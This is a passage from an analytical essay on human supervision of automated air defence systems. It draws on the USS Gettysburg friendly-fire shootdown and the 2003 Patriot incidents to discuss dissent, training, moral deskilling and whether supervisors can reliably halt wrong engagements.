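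The second default was in the chain of command. The admiral in charge of the strike group used what the Navy calls *command by negation*, in which subordinates act on their own judgement while the commander watches and can overrule them. This works like veto mode, except that a captain makes the decision instead of a computer. If the admiral or the officer watching the battle for him said nothing, the captain's decision stood.

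Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the 152-page report. At 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's standard clock, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had taken for a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The *Gettysburg* fired its missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

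Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. That may be asking too much, since he had about a minute at most and the first sign of trouble was confusing. The failure to order a hold fire afterward is much harder to excuse, because by then people on the carrier knew that the cruiser might be firing on friendly aircraft, and the order would have protected any still in the air.

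### What the crew knew

For weeks, the cruiser had been unable to distinguish friend from foe reliably. Its IFF equipment failed intermittently, and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Marine Corps Times reports that crew members wrongly believed that both were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Part of the ship's radar coverage had been reduced so that its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

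The *Gettysburg* had also operated with the ships and aircraft it was protecting for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It did not help plan the air strikes that the strike group carried out that day. An official in the group told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days", with time to try something else when a method failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training as one of three contributory factors, along with poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

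*Forceful backup* is the Navy's term for speaking up persistently when a superior seems about to make a mistake. People on watch across the strike group did not do this, although the investigators concluded that they had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown and that the Navy had trained and certified them to give such backup.

Eyer, relying on unnamed insiders, suggests how this happened. One operator on the cruiser got a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar picked the jet up again, the jet was labelled a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and a software fault delayed the message. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for others to notice. The Navy has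 not confirmed these details, though they fit its findings about IFF, Link 16 and backup.

If Eyer is right, the information that could have saved the jet was scattered among several people. The strike group as a whole may have known enough without any one sailor knowing enough. An operator who had seen a valid reply had a duty to say so, but a sailor who only had a bad feeling about a track and assumed others could see more is much less to blame for staying quiet.

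The captain's case is complicated in the same way. The investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They blamed him partly for what he had failed to do before the attack, on the grounds that he could have known about the faulty equipment and the crew's weaknesses and done something about both. But Eyer says that the Navy delivered the ship's software with faults that it never disclosed to the crew. The captain cannot be responsible for failing to discover those faults unless he ignored signs of them.

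Blame spread further than it had after the Patriot shootdowns. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The Navy says it took action against the operators involved but refuses to say what action. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the captain left the following month after a standard two-year tour, and that the redacted report does not establish whether the Navy fired him. This secrecy protects individuals, but it also keeps sailors on other ships from knowing whether the Navy punished people for firing, for keeping quiet or for neither.

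Patriot killed three airmen in 2003, while the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* alone killed 290 people. These numbers are of little use for judging which system is safer unless we know how often each one faced friendly or civilian aircraft. They do show that a service's preference for human decisions doesn't guarantee that its crews will operate safely.

### Organisations that expect to fail

Some organisations run dangerous equipment for years with remarkably few disasters. Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations*, a term they first applied to aircraft carriers, according to CSET. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations cope with the unexpected, attribute this record to five habits. Members treat small failures as signs of larger ones. They resist simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, and prepare to recover from mistakes as well as to prevent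 them. When something goes wrong, they let the person who knows most about it decide, regardless of rank.

Hawley does not think Patriot units qualify. He criticizes the Army for leaving the computer's known errors out of operator training, which means it is not treating small failures as warnings. He also says that inexperienced people hold key positions in the units, which therefore cannot defer to expertise.

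The *Gettysburg* fell short on the same two habits. Its IFF kept failing, and nobody properly reported this up the chain of command. The people who recognised the jet did not decide whether to shoot it down. So a navy with the right manuals, which gave researchers their first example of high reliability, can still send out a ship without these habits. The habits belong to particular groups of people who have worked together, and the *Gettysburg* had spent only one week of a month and a half with its strike group.

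Calling an organisation highly reliable explains nothing if people withdraw the label once it has a disaster. It is more useful to ask whether a crew had the habits of a reliable organisation before anyone knew the outcome. On the *Gettysburg*, for example, an inspector could have found the unreported IFF failures a week earlier.

Building such habits takes a lot of resources. Eyer claims that the *Gettysburg* performed badly in training before deployment, and that the Navy has too few cruisers, so it certified the ship anyway. A senior Navy official told reporters that commanders send out only ships that are "manned, trained and equipped", but also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

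### Permission to halt

Weick and Sutcliffe's story about a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* is a good model for supervisors in veto mode. The seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship diverted its airborne aircraft to bases ashore until the crew found the tool. The next day, his superiors held a ceremony to commend him.

An armed force could treat people who halt a launch in the same way, by promising not to punish anyone who does so for an honest and sensible reason, even if the target turns out to be an enemy. Devitt's prediction that overloaded supervisors will avoid intervening for fear of blame supports this approach. The five minutes without an order on the *Truman* also support it to some extent, although confusion could explain them just as well as fear could.

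The *Carl Vinson* lost some flying time. A supervisor who wrongly stops a missile may lose a ship. How sure she needs to be depends on how many people the launch might kill and on how good the remaining defences are. Suppose that an enemy missile would kill 30 sailors if it got through. Let p be the chance that the track is friendly, N the number of people aboard if it is, and q the chance that an enemy missile would get past the other defences after a halt. Halting saves more lives on average when

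p × N > (1 − p) × q × 30

| People aboard if the track is friendly | Chance that an enemy missile then gets through | Halt if the chance of a friendly track is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 290 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation gives every life the same weight. It also assumes that the supervisor must make a single, final choice, though she may be able to hold fire for a few seconds and look again. Even so, how sure she should be before stopping the missile varies widely with the circumstances. If she has no other defence, she should be fairly sure that the track is a friendly jet. If it might be a full airliner, a very small doubt is enough to justify stopping the missile. A promise not to punish supervisors for halting fire would therefore work better if commanders also told them what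 other defences were available and which aircraft might be nearby.

### Protected dissent

The Navy already expects its sailors to speak up, a duty known as forceful backup, and Wikoff wrote that a better assessment of the risks would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". But this duty does not by itself protect a junior sailor who objects and is wrong. If the Navy punishes silence after a disaster but mocks false alarms during quiet weeks, sailors will probably learn more from the mockery because they will see it much more often.

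Speaking up also achieves little unless somebody checks. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an operator who ordered a missile crew to "arm and tune". One of the crew understood that this meant preparing to fire for real, and asked, "Is this the real thing?" The operator said it was, without checking with the officer who had given permission. The sailor asked the right question, but the answer came from the person whose understanding was in doubt. A better rule would send such questions to someone with separate information.

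Objections take time and add noise. During an attack, many people are already talking on the same circuits, and a rule that any objection stops the launch would let one confused sailor keep the ship from defending itself. An objection could instead trigger one quick check if there is time, with the captain still free to fire. That would have suited the *Gettysburg*, where the investigators thought there was enough time, but it would not help against a missile a few seconds away.

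Designers can make operators less likely to dissent before anyone goes on watch. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a target-recognition program whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside the target. The program is right in these cases, so the developers remove the distracting information and the testers begin to agree with the program. Accuracy improves, but the operators now have less to disagree with, and she doubts that their agreement still amounts to meaningful control. In her view, a human check is justified only if the weapon works better with it. On that view, anyone who defends dissent has to show that it catches more errors than it causes.

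### Reviewing the launches that nobody stopped

Armed forces investigate disasters, and a supervisor who halts a launch will probably have to explain why. A launch she allows attracts little attention if it hits an enemy. Suppose a crew allowed 50 launches, all at real missiles, but checked only ten of the targets. Their record would look perfect, even though they had relied on the computer for the other 40. Reviewing a sample of successful launches could reveal this before the computer made a mistake. It would also make supervisors account for the launches they allow, as they already do for halts.

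The Senate's draft defence bill provides for a repository of failures and near misses, and Weick and Sutcliffe's emphasis on small failures supports reviewing successful engagements as well. The *Gettysburg* shootdown offers some evidence for this too. Afterwards, the Navy discovered that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the system. More than 30 of its warships had been in combat in the region. A routine review of their successful engagements might have revealed the fault earlier, because IFF would sometimes have failed when the target was hostile.

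Reviews take time from crews who are already tired. They could also slow decisions to fire if supervisors worried about how each one would look on a recording. Keeping the reviews separate from discipline would reduce this risk, although no service could promise to ignore evidence of gross negligence. The Navy at least intends to share what it has learned. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the *Gettysburg* investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to work the lessons of such accidents into training.

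### A name beside the switch

A specific person should decide when a weapon enters and leaves veto mode. Aegis practice comes close to this, since the commander selects the doctrines. Miller's view that commanders should be assigned a duty to plan for veto mode also supports it. The Patriot batteries of 2003 show the danger of leaving the decision to a default. If a named officer had been required to authorize automatic mode for a stated period, and every console had displayed the name and the time, the tactical director in the F-18 shootdown would have been much less likely to overlook that the mode was on.

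This could lead to deaths if the officer is asleep or out of contact when a salvo arrives, as the Air Force's restriction on Patriot could have. The authority therefore has to stay close to the weapon and pass automatically to a deputy if the officer is unavailable. The officer could also approve veto mode in advance for a particular kind of attack, as long as the approval expires when the attack ends.

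Giving a named person the authority to fire does not guarantee a good decision. Everyone aboard the *Gettysburg* knew who had that authority, but the captain used it while mistaken about what was in the air. If Eyer's sources are right, at least one of the captain's own operators had already seen proof that the jet was friendly.

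## Training supervisors to stop an engagement

The Navy had trained and certified the watch teams who let the *Gettysburg* fire on friendly jets, and the Army had certified the Patriot crews who shot down two aircraft in 2003. Certification is therefore weak evidence that someone can stop a wrong engagement. Major General Vane, who described the Patriot operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", asked the Army Research Laboratory in 2004 how to make them vigilant at the right moment.

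A team led by Hawley spent the summer and autumn of that year reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. It then spent five years trying to change what it had seen.

### Drills, certificates and short courses

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control as firing decisions that come from conscious problem-solving rather than from going along with the machine. By that definition, a supervisor who lets a launch go ahead without thinking has not exercised control, even if the target was a real missile.

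They found that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment. Drills suit setup because it follows a fixed sequence of steps, but an air battle has no fixed order, and crews can reach the same result in several ways. A trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. In practice, Hawley adds, the aim was to certify crews for the operational roster, and instructors took a well-performed drill as proof that a crew was ready.

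The courses were also short. Hawley and colleagues compared them with training for two similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route | 28 to 40 months |

The enlisted soldiers spent more than half of their 19-week course on maintenance. The comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, and the Israelis' 31 months of training include time spent on other duties. But the two longer programmes also tested people harder. An Israeli operator who failed a periodic exam automatically lost alert status. At the American air traffic academy, each student had roughly two instructors, one to coach and one to check skills.

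The team cites an estimate that becoming even an entry-level expert takes 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. People improve through *deliberate practice*, in which they work on specific skills while an expert watches and corrects them, so hours alone are not enough. A supervisor who spent 5,000 hours in front of a quiet screen would get almost no practice at stopping an engagement. Patriot soldiers rarely stayed that long anyway, because the Army's personnel system kept moving them to other jobs.

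### Learning when to distrust the computer

The laboratory wanted trainees to practise on confusing cases, with instructors who had recently done the job. It also wanted the Army to judge trainees on how they handled a whole battle. A debrief would have to cover whether a decision was right or wrong, and why.

Trainees would need to learn how the computer classifies tracks, in which conditions it tends to fail, and why, so that they can match their trust to the situation. This becomes harder as the computer improves. When it is nearly always right, operators check it less, and its rare failures do more damage.

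Hawley and colleagues thought that adding the two 2003 shootdowns to the syllabus would be inadequate, because the next failure would probably look different and crews would learn to handle the old ones by routine. They also estimated that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees begin to recognise it and play to win.

One open problem is that automated equipment filters information before the operator sees it, so beginners may never learn the patterns that experts rely on. Trainees might need to start on a less automated system, as a student might learn arithmetic before using a calculator.

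By 2017, Hawley had reduced his advice to three requirements for the prudent use of systems like Patriot. Users must accept that the system is fallible and build trust gradually from experience. They need expertise, which comes from hands-on work with hard cases. Developers must test the system with people early enough to change the design.

### A training session

The following session is an illustration based on the laboratory's recommendations and the incidents of 2003. Its details are invented.

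A crew begin a six-hour watch in a simulator, with their battery in veto mode. They know how often the computer misclassifies tracks, but not what will happen today. For four hours they see only airliners and returning allied jets. Then the computer reports a ballistic missile, and a neighbouring battery reports one too. Radar interference has produced both tracks, and there is no missile. The supervisor has 40 seconds to find this out. She can check why the computer classified the track as a missile, whether its path leads back to a plausible launch site, and whether a different kind of sensor has detected a launch. She should not treat the neighbouring battery's report as independent confirmation.

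An hour later, an aircraft descends towards the battery without answering the battery's IFF query, and the computer labels it an anti-radiation missile. The supervisor halts the engagement. The aircraft turns out to be a friendly jet with a dead transponder. Soon afterwards she sees a second track with nearly the same features and halts that engagement too. This one is a missile, and it kills four soldiers in the simulation. Finally, eight ballistic missiles arrive together, and she lets the battery fire at all of them.

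In the debrief, the instructor asks the trainee why she allowed each launch, including the eight that were correct. If she had time to check only three of those eight, her honest answer for the other five is that she relied on the commander's decision to use veto mode against a salvo. The instructor should accept that answer, because demanding a separate reason for each launch would teach her to invent them. If she says only that the computer is usually right, the instructor can ask what would have made her doubt it.

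The evidence was almost the same for both halts, so if the first was reasonable, the second probably was too, even though four people died. If the instructor praises one and criticises the other, the supervisor will learn to judge decisions by how they turned out, and she may hesitate next time.

A session like this contains far more false tracks than real life, which can teach supervisors to stop too many engagements. Suppose that 90 per cent of false tracks and 5 per cent of real missile tracks have no plausible launch site. If a quarter of the missile tracks in training are false, a track with no plausible launch site is false 86 per cent of the time. If only one in 100 is false in the field, the figure falls to 15 per cent. A supervisor who stopped every such engagement in the field, as she had learned to do in the simulator, would mostly be stopping the battery from hitting real missiles.

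Making false tracks as rare in the simulator as they are in the field would solve this, but training would take far too long. At one false track in 100, a trainee who saw 20 missile tracks per session would see a false one about once every five sessions. It is more practical to keep the extra false tracks and tell trainees how rare they are in the field. The long quiet watch at least gives trainees some experience of how boredom affects them.

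### What the Army took up

The laboratory worked with the Army's Air Defense School to try deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. It supplied separate training equipment, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the training worked well and was well received, but he gave no figures, and his team was judging its own project. Units could later acquire the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

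By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley thought was perhaps the Army's most important change. It had also added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Trainees learned how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

However, courses were not much longer, most of the new material was added to old curricula, and soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it. In tests of Patriot's software upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. One would expect this if crews had learned about two past accidents but not how to recognise unfamiliar ones.

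The personnel system may be the hardest part to change. Hawley and colleagues pointed to the Army's helicopter pilots as a model. Many are warrant officers, a rank that lets them spend a career flying instead of moving to staff jobs and command. A similar track for air defence would keep experts at the console and give trainees someone to learn from.

### Losing moral skill

Even a supervisor who can recognise a false track may lack practice in deciding whether to use force. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers learn to make such decisions well only by making them repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone who already makes them well. Good intentions are not enough, since even someone who wants to be honest has to learn when, how and to whom to tell the truth. If machines take over the decisions through which soldiers develop moral judgement, soldiers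 may lose that skill or never acquire it. Vallor calls this *moral deskilling* and thinks it remains a significant risk even when a human supervises the weapon.

The argument fits veto mode well, because a supervisor can go months without deciding about any target and then face the hardest track of her career with very little practice.

Other writers have since raised similar concerns. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) argues that people who work through military AI adopt a logic of speed and optimisation, and become less able to decide as moral agents. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slacken, so that armed forces gradually lose virtues people normally acquire through repeated practice on the job. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question.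 Researchers could investigate it by comparing the judgement of supervisors who had spent several years in each mode.

The Army had never taught the Patriot crews of 2003 much judgement, so they are not a clear example of skill lost through disuse. This supports Hovd's view in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) that deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what military institutions can do than from individuals failing to develop good character.

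Hovd also disputes Vallor's later claim that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not "in the classroom, or even in a simulator". If Vallor is right, the session described above could improve a supervisor's judgement of tracks but not her courage or discipline. Hovd replies that most soldiers see too little combat for it to form their character, and that decent people bring moral skills from ordinary life. His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing civilians during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson came from a disciplined family that denounced racism, and he had been active in the scouts and his church.

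We can't separate the effects of upbringing from those of military service by looking at one man's life. But Hovd's view seems more plausible for a supervisor, who needs to learn that a symbol on her screen may be an aircraft full of people, and what she can do about it in 40 seconds, rather than develop a new kind of conscience. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) allows that technology could also improve people's moral skills, though she thinks this potential is largely unrealised. One way to realise it might be a simulator that shows trainees the people who were aboard the aircraft they let the battery hit.

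### Whose launch is it?

Teaching supervisors to detect errors is different from teaching them to see themselves as responsible for a launch they didn't stop. A supervisor may notice that a track looks odd and still assume that firing is up to the computer, as participants in the drone experiment seem to have done. She needs to learn that letting the weapon fire is her decision. Another may feel responsible for every launch but not know what a false track looks like. She needs more instruction about the radar, and telling her to take responsibility will only make her anxious.

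The two kinds of teaching can support each other. Asking "why did you allow this?" after every launch teaches a supervisor to treat her silence as a decision. It may also make her check more carefully, since people in Skitka's flight simulator followed bad advice less often when they expected to have to justify themselves. Privates may need more of this teaching than officers if, as the experiments on rank suggest, they feel less that their actions are their own.

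Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American defence institute, proposes a similar change for military education in general. He thinks it focuses too much on compliance with rules and should develop officers' practical wisdom in applying them to hard cases, partly through role models who use force with integrity. He also wants commanders to reach a standard of "epistemic competence" before they authorise an AI-enabled operation, which would require them to understand the system's blind spots, the limits of its training data and the ways it fails. He argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why the system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

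Filler holds that responsibility follows authority. He compares the commander with a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently cause a collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. The comparison works well for a commander who sets a battery to veto mode and goes to bed, but poorly for the supervisor, who did not choose the crew, the mode or the number of tracks.

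So an army should be precise about which launches it asks supervisors to take responsibility for. In the session above, the supervisor should take responsibility for the three launches she checked and any others she could have checked but neglected. If one of the remaining five goes wrong and she treats it as a personal failure, she has misunderstood her role and may suffer for it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, cites research which found that physical distance does not reliably protect drone operators from moral and psychological harm, and it recommends that training and support allow for this risk. For a battery, that could include teaching supervisors beforehand which launches nobody in their position could have stopped.

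### Can anyone learn to do this reliably?

Hawley tried for years to improve Patriot training and came to doubt that training could solve the problem. In 2017, he wrote that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job.

His reasons go beyond the Army's short courses. People find it very hard to stay alert for hours when nothing unusual happens. When something does go wrong, someone who has only been watching is slower to notice and take over. Simulators are least useful for the extreme situations where a human is most needed, partly because nobody can simulate an undiscovered fault. Some systems also act too fast for even an expert to intervene. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example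 of high-frequency trading.

If Hawley is right, better training could make supervisors easier to blame without giving them much more control. An untrained supervisor can say that the Army never told her the computer made such mistakes. A trained supervisor would find that harder to claim, because an inquiry could check when she was taught about false tracks. Suppose training raises the share of wrong launches that supervisors stop in tests from 30 to 60 per cent. This would save many lives and be well worth doing, but trained supervisors would still miss four wrong launches in ten, so missing one would be poor evidence that a particular supervisor was careless. The Army could still cite her training as proof that a human was in control, and blame her for failing to stop the launch.

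Inquiries could guard against this by showing a recording of the same screens to other trained supervisors, mixed in with ordinary tracks and without saying which one mattered. If most of them also allowed the launch, it would be unfair to blame her, and the inquiry should look instead at the people who relied on her to stop it. If nearly all of them stopped it, she would have more to explain. The test would be imperfect, because volunteers in a quiet room know that something is probably wrong and are not afraid of dying. But it would have been a better guide to what the tactical director could have seen in 2003 than the opinion of a board that already knew about the F-18.

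Hawley objects to relying on the supervisor as if training had made her dependable, but he does not conclude that armies should give up either training or automation.

One reply is to use veto mode less. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends first deciding where AI is too risky to use at all, and only then providing a well-prepared and well-supported human. If a battery enters veto mode only for a ten-minute salvo, no one has to stay vigilant all night. But the supervisor can judge the fewest tracks during a salvo. Restricting veto mode to salvos therefore reduces the harm she might fail to prevent, but does not make her much better at preventing it.

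Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot when it defends against missiles. The group presents the minimum as necessary but not sufficient for oversight. It also says an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, so by its own account five seconds would not be enough.

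Engineers could also give supervisors better points to intervene. Hawley considers Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode the system's major problem. A battery could instead fire automatically at tracks that fit a missile in every respect, and wait for approval when a track is doubtful, for example because it has no plausible launch site. The supervisor would then spend her limited time on the cases where she might make a difference. This would work only for doubts that the computer can detect, and it would not remove the need for training. Hawley recalls in Armed Forces Journal that his team was mildly surprised that each improvement to Patriot's controls changed how crews had to work, and so what they had to learn.

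The most radical reply is to shift the effort to the people who design the weapon and set its mode. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. Any system has to balance missed threats against wrong attacks, and he thinks armed forces should set that balance beforehand rather than leave it to an operator under fire. Critics say battle is too unpredictable for a computer, and he replies that a stressed human may do no better in a situation nobody foresaw. Under his proposal, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing rather than second-guess its individual decisions.

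Hawley's objection mostly does not apply to training commanders to decide whether to use veto mode, because they usually have time to think and do not have to stay alert for a rare event. Instructors could test commanders with different mixtures of traffic and threats, and refuse authority to switch on the mode to anyone who could not explain when the computer was likely to be wrong.

But Santoro's operators would still have to notice a rare failure during a long watch, which people do badly. They would also have few engagements to learn from. American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the whole 2003 invasion, so several aircraft might be lost before operators could see a pattern in the engagements. They would do better to look for odd classifications among the much larger number of tracks that the battery never fires at.

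Santoro's case against overrides is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system. But when an air traffic controller calls about a damaged transport plane, the supervisor has information that the computer lacks. Commanders who did not foresee the emergency cannot decide in advance whether she should halt the launch. She needs to have practised taking such a call, finding the right track and halting the launch, and she needs the authority to halt it without first asking whoever set the mode.
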